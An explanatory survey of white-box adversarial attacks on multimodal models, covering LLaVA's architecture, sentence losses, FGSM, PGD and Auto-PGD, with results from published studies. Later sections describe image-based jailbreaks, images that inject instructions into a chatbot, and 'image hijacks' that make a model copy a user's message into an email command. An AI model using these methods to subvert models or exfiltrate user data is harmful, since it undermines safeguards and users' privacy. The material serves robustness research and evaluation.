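# White-box adversarial attacks on multimodal AI models

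## How multimodal models work and what access an attacker has

A multimodal AI model takes in more than one kind of data, most often images and text. Research on attacking such models deals mainly with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can make a model describe a car as a bus, or answer a request it should refuse. An attack is white-box when the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and can therefore calculate how each pixel affects the output.

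*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces adversarial attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Szegedy's and Biggio's groups independently found that an attacker could use a model's own gradients to efficiently compute inputs that fool it. Szegedy's group attacked deep image classifiers, which give a picture one label, and coined the name "adversarial examples". *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how research spread over the following decade from white-box attacks to attacks with less access, and from classifiers to models that combine images and text. By 2023 the research had reached chat models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain,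 Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey, lists several attacks from that year. Zhao's group manipulated the answers of open vision-language models, Dong's group got Google's Bard to misdescribe images, and Qi's group used an altered image as a jailbreak, an input that makes a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers have not yet settled why adversarial examples exist.

### From pixels to an answer

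LLaVA, an open vision-language model, is a convenient example because its parts are few and public. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it in *Visual Instruction Tuning* by joining two existing networks. They connected the vision encoder of CLIP, a widely reused model that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), to Vicuna, an open language model. One of their examples pairs a photograph of people loading luggage into a black sport utility vehicle in an underground garage with the question of what type of vehicle it shows.

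A computer represents the photograph as a grid of numbers. According to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA-1.5 pads the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the resized photograph contains 338,688 numbers. The encoder divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide, and produces one vector per patch, 576 in all.

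These vectors are in the wrong format for the language model, which works on vectors of its own, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). A projection converts them. In the original LLaVA it is a single matrix of weights, W:

Z = g(X), H = W · Z

Here X is the image, g the vision encoder, Z the encoder's output and H the converted vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead of the matrix. In the version with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, this network converts vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096, the size that the language model uses for text, according to *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data. The 576 converted vectors then go into the same sequence as the vectors of the question. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to these models, calls them "visual words", which is an apt name, although each one does not necessarily correspond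 to an actual word.

From here on the machinery is that of an ordinary language model. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next token of the answer, the software picks one and appends it, and the calculation runs again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × …

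The probability of each token depends on the image. The model computes these probabilities from the pixels using arithmetic that responds smoothly to small changes. Only the final choice of a token is discontinuous. A slight change to one pixel therefore produces a slight, calculable change in the probability of any given answer.

Some models use cross-attention instead of putting the image into the sequence of words. In DeepMind's Flamingo, extra layers inside the language model compare the vector at each text position with the image vectors, then add a weighted mixture of the image vectors to it, with more weight on those that match better. A learned gate controls how much of the mixture is added. *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of commonly attacked models, which lists OpenFlamingo and Otter as cross-attention models and LLaVA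 and MiniGPT-4 as models with a plain projection. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a third kind of connector, the Q-Former, a small network that condenses the image into a fixed number of vectors.

An attacker who holds the weights can use the same basic approach with either type of connector, because an unbroken chain of calculations links the image's pixels to the output probabilities. The connector only changes where the image enters that chain. In LLaVA, the visual vectors pass through every layer of the language model alongside the text, while cross-attention brings in the image's influence at particular layers. The chain also remains unbroken in newer models with refinements, such as InternVL3.5, which takes 448 by 448 pixels and merges each 2 by 2 block of visual vectors into one.

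### Loss, gradient and budget

An attacker needs a loss, which is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the output the attacker has chosen. For a model that writes text, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen answer. As an invented example, suppose each word is one token and the model gives the words "a black SUV" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. Their product is 0.684 and the loss is 0.38. For "a red bus" the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.01 and 0.1, which gives a product of 0.0009 and a loss of 7.0. An attacker who wants the model to answer "a red bus" looks for pixel changes that bring that loss down towards zero.

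The gradient tells them which changes. It is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each input value changes, so for LLaVA-1.5 it has 338,688 entries. If the entry for one pixel's green value is −0.5, then raising that value by 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) lowers the loss by about 0.005. That is next to nothing, but there are several hundred thousand values to adjust at once. The chain rule of calculus gives all the entries together by multiplying the rates of change of the successive stages:

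∂L/∂X = ∂L/∂H · ∂H/∂Z · ∂Z/∂X

Developers use the same procedure to train models, but they adjust the weights and keep the images fixed, while an attacker does the reverse. Calculating the gradient takes roughly one forward and one backward pass through the network. An outsider who could only submit images and see the output probabilities would need 338,688 extra queries to estimate the same gradient one value at a time, though more efficient methods need far fewer. Images suit this kind of search better than text does because pixels, unlike words, can change by small amounts.

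The perturbation, written δ, is the change added to the original input. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed, and a norm is the rule for measuring it:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Jain and colleagues list four commonly used norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, every value in the picture can change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a green value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The L₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the L₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L₀ norm is the number of values changed.

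A change that is small under one norm can be large under another. Shifting every value in the LLaVA-1.5 image by the full 8/255 gives an L₂ norm of about 18.3 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), yet the picture looks almost unchanged. Raising a single value from zero to full brightness gives an L₂ norm of only 1, but the change is about 32 times the L∞ budget. A sticker on a road sign is an L₀-style attack, which makes large changes in a small area. A budget is therefore only a rough measure of whether a person would notice the change, and it matters only if there is a person to deceive. Someone who uploads their own image to a chatbot to jailbreak it has little reason to keep the perturbation faint.

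A targeted attack seeks one chosen output, and an untargeted attack any wrong output. Writing F for the model, the two problems are:

targeted: find the δ that minimises L(F(X + δ), Y_target), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

untargeted: find the δ that maximises L(F(X + δ), Y_true), with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can switch between targeted and untargeted attacks just by changing the objective. For a classifier with a fixed list of labels, there is little more to the distinction. Free text complicates it because many different sentences can describe the same photograph correctly. An attack that makes "a black SUV" improbable may only produce "a dark off-road car", which is still a correct description. Jailbreaks pose a different problem, since any of a large number of forbidden answers would satisfy the attacker. Jain and colleagues define that goal separately, as maximising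 the probability that the output contains harmful content.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that meet a study's own definition of success, so it can vary widely with that definition. Suppose an attack alters 100 photographs of cars to make a model output "a red bus". The model might give exactly those words for 40 of them, mention a bus somewhere for 65, and get the vehicle wrong in some way for 90. The same attack has a success rate of 40%, 65% or 90%, depending on the definition. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in this field are "routinely incomparable" because it lacks reliable shared benchmarks. A success rate is of little use when reported without its definition, the attack's budget and the model tested.

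### Three levels of access

The discussion so far assumes that the attacker can backpropagate through the whole model. Researchers classify attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box according to how much of the system they know, but the definitions differ slightly between papers.

In the general definitions of Vassilev and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture (how the network's layers fit together) and the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and perhaps the ability to submit queries. Grey-box covers the range between, and one of their examples is an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not its training data. Jain and colleagues ask less of a white-box attacker, namely the architecture, parameters and gradients, with the training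 pipeline only "in some cases". Their grey-box attacker typically has one component, such as the vision encoder. Zhang and colleagues also move query attacks from black-box to grey-box, on the ground that the answers leak information about the target. The same attacker can therefore carry different labels:

| What the attacker has | Vassilev and colleagues | Jain and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
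|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, architecture and training data | white-box | white-box | white-box |
| Weights and architecture, no training data | grey-box | white-box | grey-box |
| The vision encoder only | grey-box | grey-box | grey-box |
| Answers to queries | black-box | black-box | grey-box |
| No contact with the target, only a substitute model | black-box | black-box | black-box |

The second row matters most because it describes anyone who downloads an open model. Jain and colleagues' label fits this attacker better. The gradient formula does not include the training data, so someone with the weights and architecture can compute the same gradients as the developer. The NIST taxonomy itself omits the training data when it covers white-box attacks on finished models, and requires only the architecture and parameters.

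However, the stricter NIST definition includes knowledge of the defences, and that part is worth keeping because an adaptive attack needs such knowledge. A commercial product may add input filters and hidden instructions to a model. An attacker who has the model's weights but does not know about these additions has white-box access to the model but not to the product.

Published research assumes restricted access more often than full access. Jain and colleagues tabulated 65 studies, 58 of which involve images or video. Of the 65, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 mix several levels. Gradients are used in more than just the white-box studies, because many black-box attacks compute an adversarial image on a substitute model that the attacker can open, then try it on the closed target. The survey classifies these attacks by the access to the target. The count also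 includes studies of tampering with training data and excludes work that has not been peer reviewed. It shows what access researchers chose to assume and doesn't measure how often each kind of attack works.

### Who has the weights

The developer of a closed model has full access to it, as does anyone the developer grants it to. When a model's weights are downloadable, anyone with the hardware to run the model forwards and backwards has full access.

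How much this matters depends partly on the quality of the downloadable models, which is high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the leading open models' scores on a composite index with the dates when a publicly available closed model first reached them. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both indices measure general capability, so neither lag carries over directly to image understanding or resistance to attack.

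White-box experiments may lag behind current models. The open models in the table by Dai and colleagues, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, all date from 2023. They are small and simply built, so attacking them takes little compute and comparing them is easy. But a high success rate against a 2023 model shows only that gradient-based attacks work on that model. Whether they work as well on a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro has to be tested separately.

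Closed systems can also contain an open vision encoder. Training a good encoder is expensive, so developers reuse existing ones. The seven open models in Dai and colleagues' table use only two encoder designs. Liu and colleagues kept LLaVA's encoder frozen while they trained first the projection alone on 595,000 image-text pairs, then the projection and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. LLaVA's encoder therefore has the same weights as the public CLIP encoder.

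Suppose a company builds a closed product the same way. Its language model receives the image only as H = W · g(X), and g is public. An attacker can take the photograph of the black SUV and a second photograph, X′, of a red bus, and search for a perturbation δ that makes g(X + δ) nearly equal to g(X′). Computing the gradient for this search requires only the encoder. If the search succeeds, the language model receives nearly the same vectors for the altered SUV photograph as it would for the bus, and is likely to describe a bus, even though the attacker has no access to W or the language model's weights. This is grey-box access in Jain and colleagues' sense.

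The argument holds only if the company used that encoder without changing its weights. If the company trained the encoder further, the public copy is only a substitute model, and the attack has to transfer, meaning it must work on a model it was not built on. Outsiders often cannot tell which case applies. Dai and colleagues, for example, had to leave the encoder column blank for GPT-4V and Google's Gemini.

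## Computing an adversarial image from the gradient

Once the attacker has the gradient, they must decide how far to move each pixel value within the budget. In 2013, Szegedy's group made the first adversarial images for deep networks with a general-purpose optimiser, a method the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) calls "time-consuming and impractical". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the optimiser with a formula that needs only one gradient.

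### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The formula comes from a linear approximation of the loss. Write g₁, g₂, … gₙ for the entries of the gradient at the original image. For a small perturbation,

L(X + δ) ≈ L(X) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an L∞ budget each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to +ε, whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where gᵢ is negative it is −ε. In one line:

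δ = ε · sign(∇_X L(F(X), Y_true))

Here ∇_X L is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1, −1 or 0. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). As far as the approximation holds, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen output and subtracts the expression instead of adding it.

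Under an L∞ budget, the best single step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel value with a gradient of 0.5 moves as far as one with a gradient of 0.0001. The budget limits each value's change separately, so every value can move by the full ε. An L₂ budget limits the combined size of the changes, so moving one value further reduces how far the others can move. The best single step is then the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

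An invented linear model shows how much such tiny changes can add up to. Suppose it multiplies each of the 338,688 values in a 336 by 336 colour photograph by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means "bus" and a negative one "car". Every weight has a size of 0.001, some positive and some negative, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. The gradient of the score is simply the list of weights. If the attacker follows its signs, every value pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

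338,688 × 0.0314 × 0.001 ≈ 10.6

Now suppose someone tosses a coin for each value and moves it up or down by the same 8/255. The pushes mostly cancel. They average zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is

√338,688 × 0.0314 × 0.001 ≈ 0.018

Both perturbations change every value in the picture by the same amount. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of "bus" against "car", the first perturbation multiplies those odds by about 40,000, while the second changes them by less than 2%.

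The two results differ by a factor of about 582, the square root of 338,688. Pushes of equal size in the same direction add up to n times one push, where n is the number of pushes. If their directions are random, the typical total is √n times one push, because their squares add up instead, so the ratio between the two totals is √n. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the factor is about 55. Real gradients have entries of unequal size, which lowers the factor. It falls to about 464 if the weights follow a bell curve, and far lower if a handful of pixels dominate the score.

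Goodfellow and colleagues generalized the first calculation, showing that the score shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. They also found that random noise is a poor substitute for the gradient. Networks they trained on images with added noise misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of FGSM images of handwritten digits, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for the same type of network trained without noise.

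FGSM is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of a quarter of the brightness range. That budget is large, though people can still read the digits. Attacks on deep networks that classify photographs need a much smaller budget. In their best-known example, a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon after a change no larger than the smallest brightness step an 8-bit image can store.

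Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this success that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. That conclusion has not held up well. Many networks compute a function made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces between an image and its FGSM version. The two lay on different pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than a random one. Zhang and colleagues list other objections, including that the linear account may fail for large perturbations, but note that FGSM remains in wide use. The attack can work on networks that are less linear than the theory claims, because it only has to get most of the signs right. With several hundred thousand values, it can work even when many are wrong. But if the loss curves between the original image and the edge of the budget, signs computed at the start will be partly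 wrong by the end.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced this as the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). They changed each pixel value by 1 per step on a 0 to 255 scale, and after each step they clipped any value that exceeded the budget back to its limit. With a budget of 8, they took ten steps.

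A comparison of the methods used all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest perturbation budgets, but raising the budget to 32 barely reduced it further. Accuracy approached zero only near 128, where the perturbation also made the pictures unrecognisable to people. The iterative method found finer perturbations that fooled the classifier more often and left the picture intact.

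Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised this as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for optimisation under a constraint. With random starting points added, it became the field's default attack. In the untargeted form it runs as follows:

1. Draw a random perturbation within the budget and add it to the original image.
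2. Run the model on the result, compute the loss, and work backwards to the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project: if the perturbation now exceeds the budget, replace the image with the nearest one that doesn't.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds, then, if the computing budget allows, start again from another random point.

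The third and fourth steps together are

X₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Π( Xₜ + α · sign(∇_X L(F(Xₜ), Y_true)) )

where Π is the projection. For an L∞ budget, projecting just means clipping each value separately. If a step takes a green value from its original 120 to 129 under a budget of 8, the projection puts it back to 128. Values must also stay between 0 and 255. For an L₂ budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε. PGD thus fixes the budget and looks for the worst loss inside it, whereas DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision.

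If the step size α is too small, the search ends before it reaches the edge of the budget, and if α is too large, the search jumps back and forth across the best points. For small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2. They trained a network on seven-step attacks, which can move up to 14 in total, most of the way across the allowed range of 16. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing only with FGSM would therefore have overstated the network's resistance by at least ten percentage points.

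An attack may begin with a random perturbation to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum, a point where every small step lowers the loss although the loss is higher elsewhere (*The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, 2022). To study how much local optima matter, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found many separate optima, about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would find much better optima.

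Restarts can still change the result, because an attack counts as successful if any one start succeeds, and a slightly higher loss is enough for an image close to the threshold. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a network's accuracy under attack only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but an outside tester who ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts got it down to 52.9%. The tester used a sample of 1,000 images, so a point or two of that drop may be chance, but probably not all of it.

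Comparisons between models seem less sensitive than absolute success rates. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeated its attacks on CLIP and other image models with three random starts per image. Success rates rose throughout, but the designs that had been more vulnerable remained so.

### Auto-PGD, and why the optimiser changes the result

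Most papers on defences report robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still labels correctly under a particular attack. This figure can only overstate the model's robustness, because the attack may miss adversarial images that exist. A badly chosen step size, for example, makes the attack fail more often and so makes the model look more robust than it is.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, aimed to remove the need for testers to choose a step size. They found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops improving, however many steps remain, and cannot adjust when it stalls. Their version, Auto-PGD, requires testers to choose only the number of steps and sets everything else by fixed rules.

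The algorithm begins with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, so that it searches widely at first. Each step includes a quarter of the previous one, which smooths the path. At set checkpoints, the algorithm decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, closer together towards the end, when the search is local. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far.

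Auto-PGD alone gives a modest gain over ordinary PGD. Croce and Hein ran it and several versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks built to resist attack. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed setting and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Changing the loss made a bigger difference. The average fell to 48.53% when Auto-PGD maximised a loss based on the gaps between the model's highest scores instead of the usual negative log-probability.

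They got the largest corrections with AutoAttack, which combines both versions of Auto-PGD with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds. Across 49 published models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 points below the published figure in 13 cases, and more than 30 points below in 8. For Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network, it fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. Their conjecture therefore held up fairly well for their own network, but badly for many later ones tested with the same kind of attack. AutoAttack is still in use. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a study of how to make CLIP more robust, tests with it and with ten-step PGD.

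### When the output is a sentence

All these attacks carry over to a vision-language model once there is a loss for a whole sentence. Its probability is a product, so the negative logarithm turns into a sum with one term per token. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, write it in the standard form:

L = −[ log p(y₁ | X, q) + log p(y₂ | y₁, X, q) + … + log p(y_T | y₁ … y₍T−1₎, X, q) ]

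Here q is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. In the earlier invented example, the model gave the words "a", "red" and "bus" probabilities of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.1. Their loss terms are 0.1, 4.6 and 2.3, so most of the total loss of 7.0 comes from "red".

The third term is the probability of "bus" after the words "a red". Left alone, the model would have written "a black" and never reached that point. The attacker therefore feeds the model the chosen answer and computes the probability of each token given the chosen tokens before it. This is teacher forcing, a standard technique for training language models. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used it to attack LLaVA and similar models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. Teacher forcing lets the model compute all the terms in a single forward pass instead of one pass per token. It also avoids the step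 of picking a word, which would break the chain of smooth calculations.

Teacher forcing computes each token's probability as if the model had already written the chosen tokens before it, which may not happen in practice, so a low loss does not always mean success. If the first chosen token is only the second most probable, software that always picks the most probable token will depart from the chosen answer immediately, however probable the attack has made the later tokens. But when the total loss is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the probability of the whole answer exceeds one half, and so does that of every token in it. Each chosen token is then the most probable at its position, so the same software will write the chosen answer in full.

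Untargeted attacks on captions must account for the many correct ways to describe an image. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo on photographs that each came with five human-written captions. They ran Auto-PGD against each caption in turn, then started the final round from the perturbed image that had worsened the model's own caption most.

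Computing the gradient of the sentence loss starts with the scores that the model converts into probabilities. At each position, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score equals that token's probability, minus 1 if it is the chosen token. In the example, the derivative at the second position is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 for "red" and 0.8 for "black". Raising the score of "red" and lowering that of "black" therefore reduces the loss, while changing the scores of other words with low probabilities has little effect.

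The attacker then applies the chain rule backward through the network, one layer at a time. The language model's layers pass information from the image positions to the answer positions, and the backward calculation follows the same links in reverse. In LLaVA-1.5, this gives 4,096 rates of change for each of the 576 visual vectors, about 2.4 million in all. Working back through the projection gives 1,024 per vector, about 590,000 in all. Working back through the vision encoder gives 338,688, one for each colour value of each pixel. The attacker uses the signs of these rates to adjust the pixels, projects the result back into the allowed range, and repeats the calculation.

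### Where the procedure breaks

Low numerical precision can reduce the gradient to zero. In an untargeted attack, the rate at which the loss changes with the correct answer's score is that answer's probability minus 1. When the probability is close to 1, this rate and the rates for all the other scores are close to zero. If the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, the gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD has no direction in which to change the image. This happens at probabilities above about 0.99976 in 16-bit half precision and above about 0.99999997 in 32-bit single precision.

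In Croce and Hein's tests, a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon's group kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the usual loss, compared with 81.30% on unaltered images. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. In a separate test, they divided the network's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, and ordinary PGD worked much better. Nearly every entry of the gradient had been zero only because the scores were large. A targeted attack is less exposed to this problem because the chosen answer starts out improbable, so the loss changes with that answer's score at a rate close to −1.

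Saving the finished image also introduces rounding errors. PGD works with real numbers, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each value shifts by up to half a unit. These shifts are more or less random, and in the linear example they typically change the score by about 0.0007, compared with the attack's 10.6. Rounding therefore matters little at a budget of 8/255. It doesn't change an FGSM perturbation with that budget, which already consists of whole numbers. But it erases any perturbation smaller than half a unit.

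Resizing need not weaken an attack if the attacker knows about it. Suppose software shrinks a photograph from 1,344 pixels wide to 336 by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. A perturbation with random signs within each block would shrink to about a quarter of its strength. But averaging is a smooth calculation, so the attacker can include it as another factor in the chain rule, and the gradient then pushes all sixteen pixels in a block the same way. JPEG compression is harder to handle because it converts small blocks of the picture into frequencies and rounds them, the finest detail most coarsely. Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker needs a smooth approximation of it to compute a useful gradient.

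Image processing that the attacker doesn't know about is a more serious obstacle, though the evidence is mixed. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and fed the photographs to the classifier. A large fraction still fooled it, even though the attack did not account for the printer or camera. By contrast, Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to adversarial images before a vision-language model received them. The attacker in their test had the weights and gradients but did not know about the transformations. The model's performance recovered from near zero to roughly that of models hardened against attack.

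The two experiments differ in most respects, including the models and the measure of success. Their results may differ because one attack had tuned its pixels more finely than the other. Kurakin and colleagues used the one-step method for most of their experiments, and they warned that photographing an image could destroy perturbations that depend on exact pixel values. An attacker who knows that the transformations are random can average gradients over many of them, so Malik and colleagues' result is better evidence that attacks weaken when the attacker doesn't know how the image will be processed than that the transformations are a lasting defence.

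### Memory and computing costs

Computing a gradient takes more memory than only running the model, because the backward pass reuses each layer's intermediate results, which a forward pass alone can discard once the next layer has used them. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model occupy 14 gigabytes at half precision and 28 at single precision. As a rough estimate, the intermediate results for one image and a short question add about 3 gigabytes at half precision. An attacker who is short of memory can store only some of these results and recompute the rest, which takes longer. Training the same model takes far more memory, because the developer must also store a gradient for every weight and the optimiser's state.

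The number of gradients per image varies enormously between attacks:

| Attack | Model attacked | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | any | 1 |
| Basic iterative method, budget 8/255 (Kurakin and colleagues) | ImageNet classifier | 10 |
| PGD, strongest CIFAR-10 test (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 classifier | 20 |
| PGD (Carlini and colleagues) | LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, LLaMA Adapter | up to 500 |
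| Targeted attack (Schlarmann and colleagues) | LLaVA-1.5 | 10,000 |

Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether the attack needed so many steps by trying to make LLaVA-1.5 produce each of six chosen sentences on 25 images. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, 10,000 steps always succeeded, but 500 steps succeeded in only 59.3% of cases, ranging from 7 of the 25 images for the hardest sentence to all 25 for the easiest. With a budget of 4/255, 500 steps were always enough. At a small perturbation budget, a model can therefore look robust only because the attack stopped too early.

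They also saved time by doing some of the computation at lower precision. An earlier attack by two members of the group used single precision throughout and took 5 hours and 8 minutes for a test on 200 images, about 92 seconds per image. The new procedure first attacked every image at half precision, then used single precision only on those whose captions were not yet ruined. It took 40 minutes, or 12 seconds per image.

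The new attack was also stronger, by a wide margin when the model was hard to break. They gave OpenFlamingo a vision encoder hardened by adversarial training and scored its captions by their similarity to human ones. With a perturbation budget of 2/255, the old attack lowered the score to 67.9 and the new one to 30.4. With the ordinary encoder, the scores were 5.7 and 1.3, so either attack would have led to the same conclusion. They also checked that the hardened encoder works in the larger, 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, but only on unaltered images, because attacking that model would have taken too much computing.

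## What an adversarial image can make a model say or do

PGD raises or lowers a loss, so what the model writes depends on the loss the attacker chose. Most attacks on images make a correct answer unlikely, make a chosen answer likely, or move the vision encoder's output towards that of another input. The first two need gradients through the whole model, while the third needs only the encoder.

### Making the correct caption unlikely

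An attacker who will settle for any wrong description raises the loss of a right one:

maximise over δ: L(F(X + δ, q), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here L is the sentence loss from earlier, q is the prompt, and y is a human-written caption for the picture. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, used this loss to attack OpenFlamingo. They were worried about honest users who give a model a picture that somebody else has tampered with, so the changes had to be hard to see. They ran 500 steps of Auto-PGD with budgets of 1/255 and 4/255 on 1,000 samples from each of four test sets.

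CIDEr scores a caption by counting the word sequences it shares with human captions of the same picture, giving rare sequences more weight. On photographs from the COCO collection, the attack lowered the model's CIDEr score from 84.0 to 9.6 at the smaller budget and to 1.7 at the larger one, 4/255. The score at the larger budget is lower than that of human captions shuffled at random among the photographs, which is about 3.0. Accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 34.7% to 1.9% at the smaller budget and 1.1% at the larger one.

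The altered pictures mostly produced fluent captions that described something else. The model captioned a herd of horses as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket, and a line of elephants as a kitten. The attacker cannot choose the new caption because the loss does not include a target caption.

### Making a chosen sentence likely

To get a particular sentence, the attacker puts it in place of the correct caption and minimises the loss:

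minimise over δ: L(F(X + δ, q), ŷ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ŷ is the chosen sentence. This is a harder problem, since almost any move away from the right caption ruins it but few moves lead to one exact sentence. Schlarmann and Hein compared the two on 100 photographs at 1/255. Ten steps brought the caption score down to 38.6, but no image yet produced the chosen sentence. The success rate for the chosen sentence was 12% after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000.

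In the larger test, with 500 steps, a four-word sentence appeared in the output for 51.7% of images at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. The rates for an eight-word sentence were 4.0% and 83.8%. Length probably explains part of the gap, because each extra token is another chance for the model to deviate from the target sentence. But the sentences also differed in content, and the study doesn't separate the two effects.

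The chosen sentence can also be an instruction. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) altered an image so that the model's first reply says it will follow a certain instruction, such as talking like a pirate. A chatbot adds its earlier replies to the input for each new one, so the image only has to control the first reply. After that, the instruction is in the conversation as ordinary text, and the model tends to obey it.

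The attack worked on LLaVA and on PandaGPT, an open chatbot that also accepts sound, and LLaVA could still answer questions about the altered picture. However, the attack is easy to notice because the user sees the instruction in the first reply. The paper gives only a handful of worked examples, reports no success rates and sets no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it shows little more than that the attack is possible.

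### One image for many questions

Someone who plants an image on a website does not know what a user will ask about it. The usual answer is to add up the loss over many questions:

minimise over δ: Σ_q L(F(X + δ, q), ŷ(q))

The target ŷ(q) may be the same for every question or may depend on it. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, first released in 2023, took the questions from a public set of 52,000 instructions and attacked a version of LLaVA with a 13-billion-parameter language model. Each image took up to 12 hours on one high-end processor. Apart from jailbreak images, they tried three goals:

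| Budget | Write a fixed sentence | Copy the user's message into an email command | Treat a false fact as true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% |

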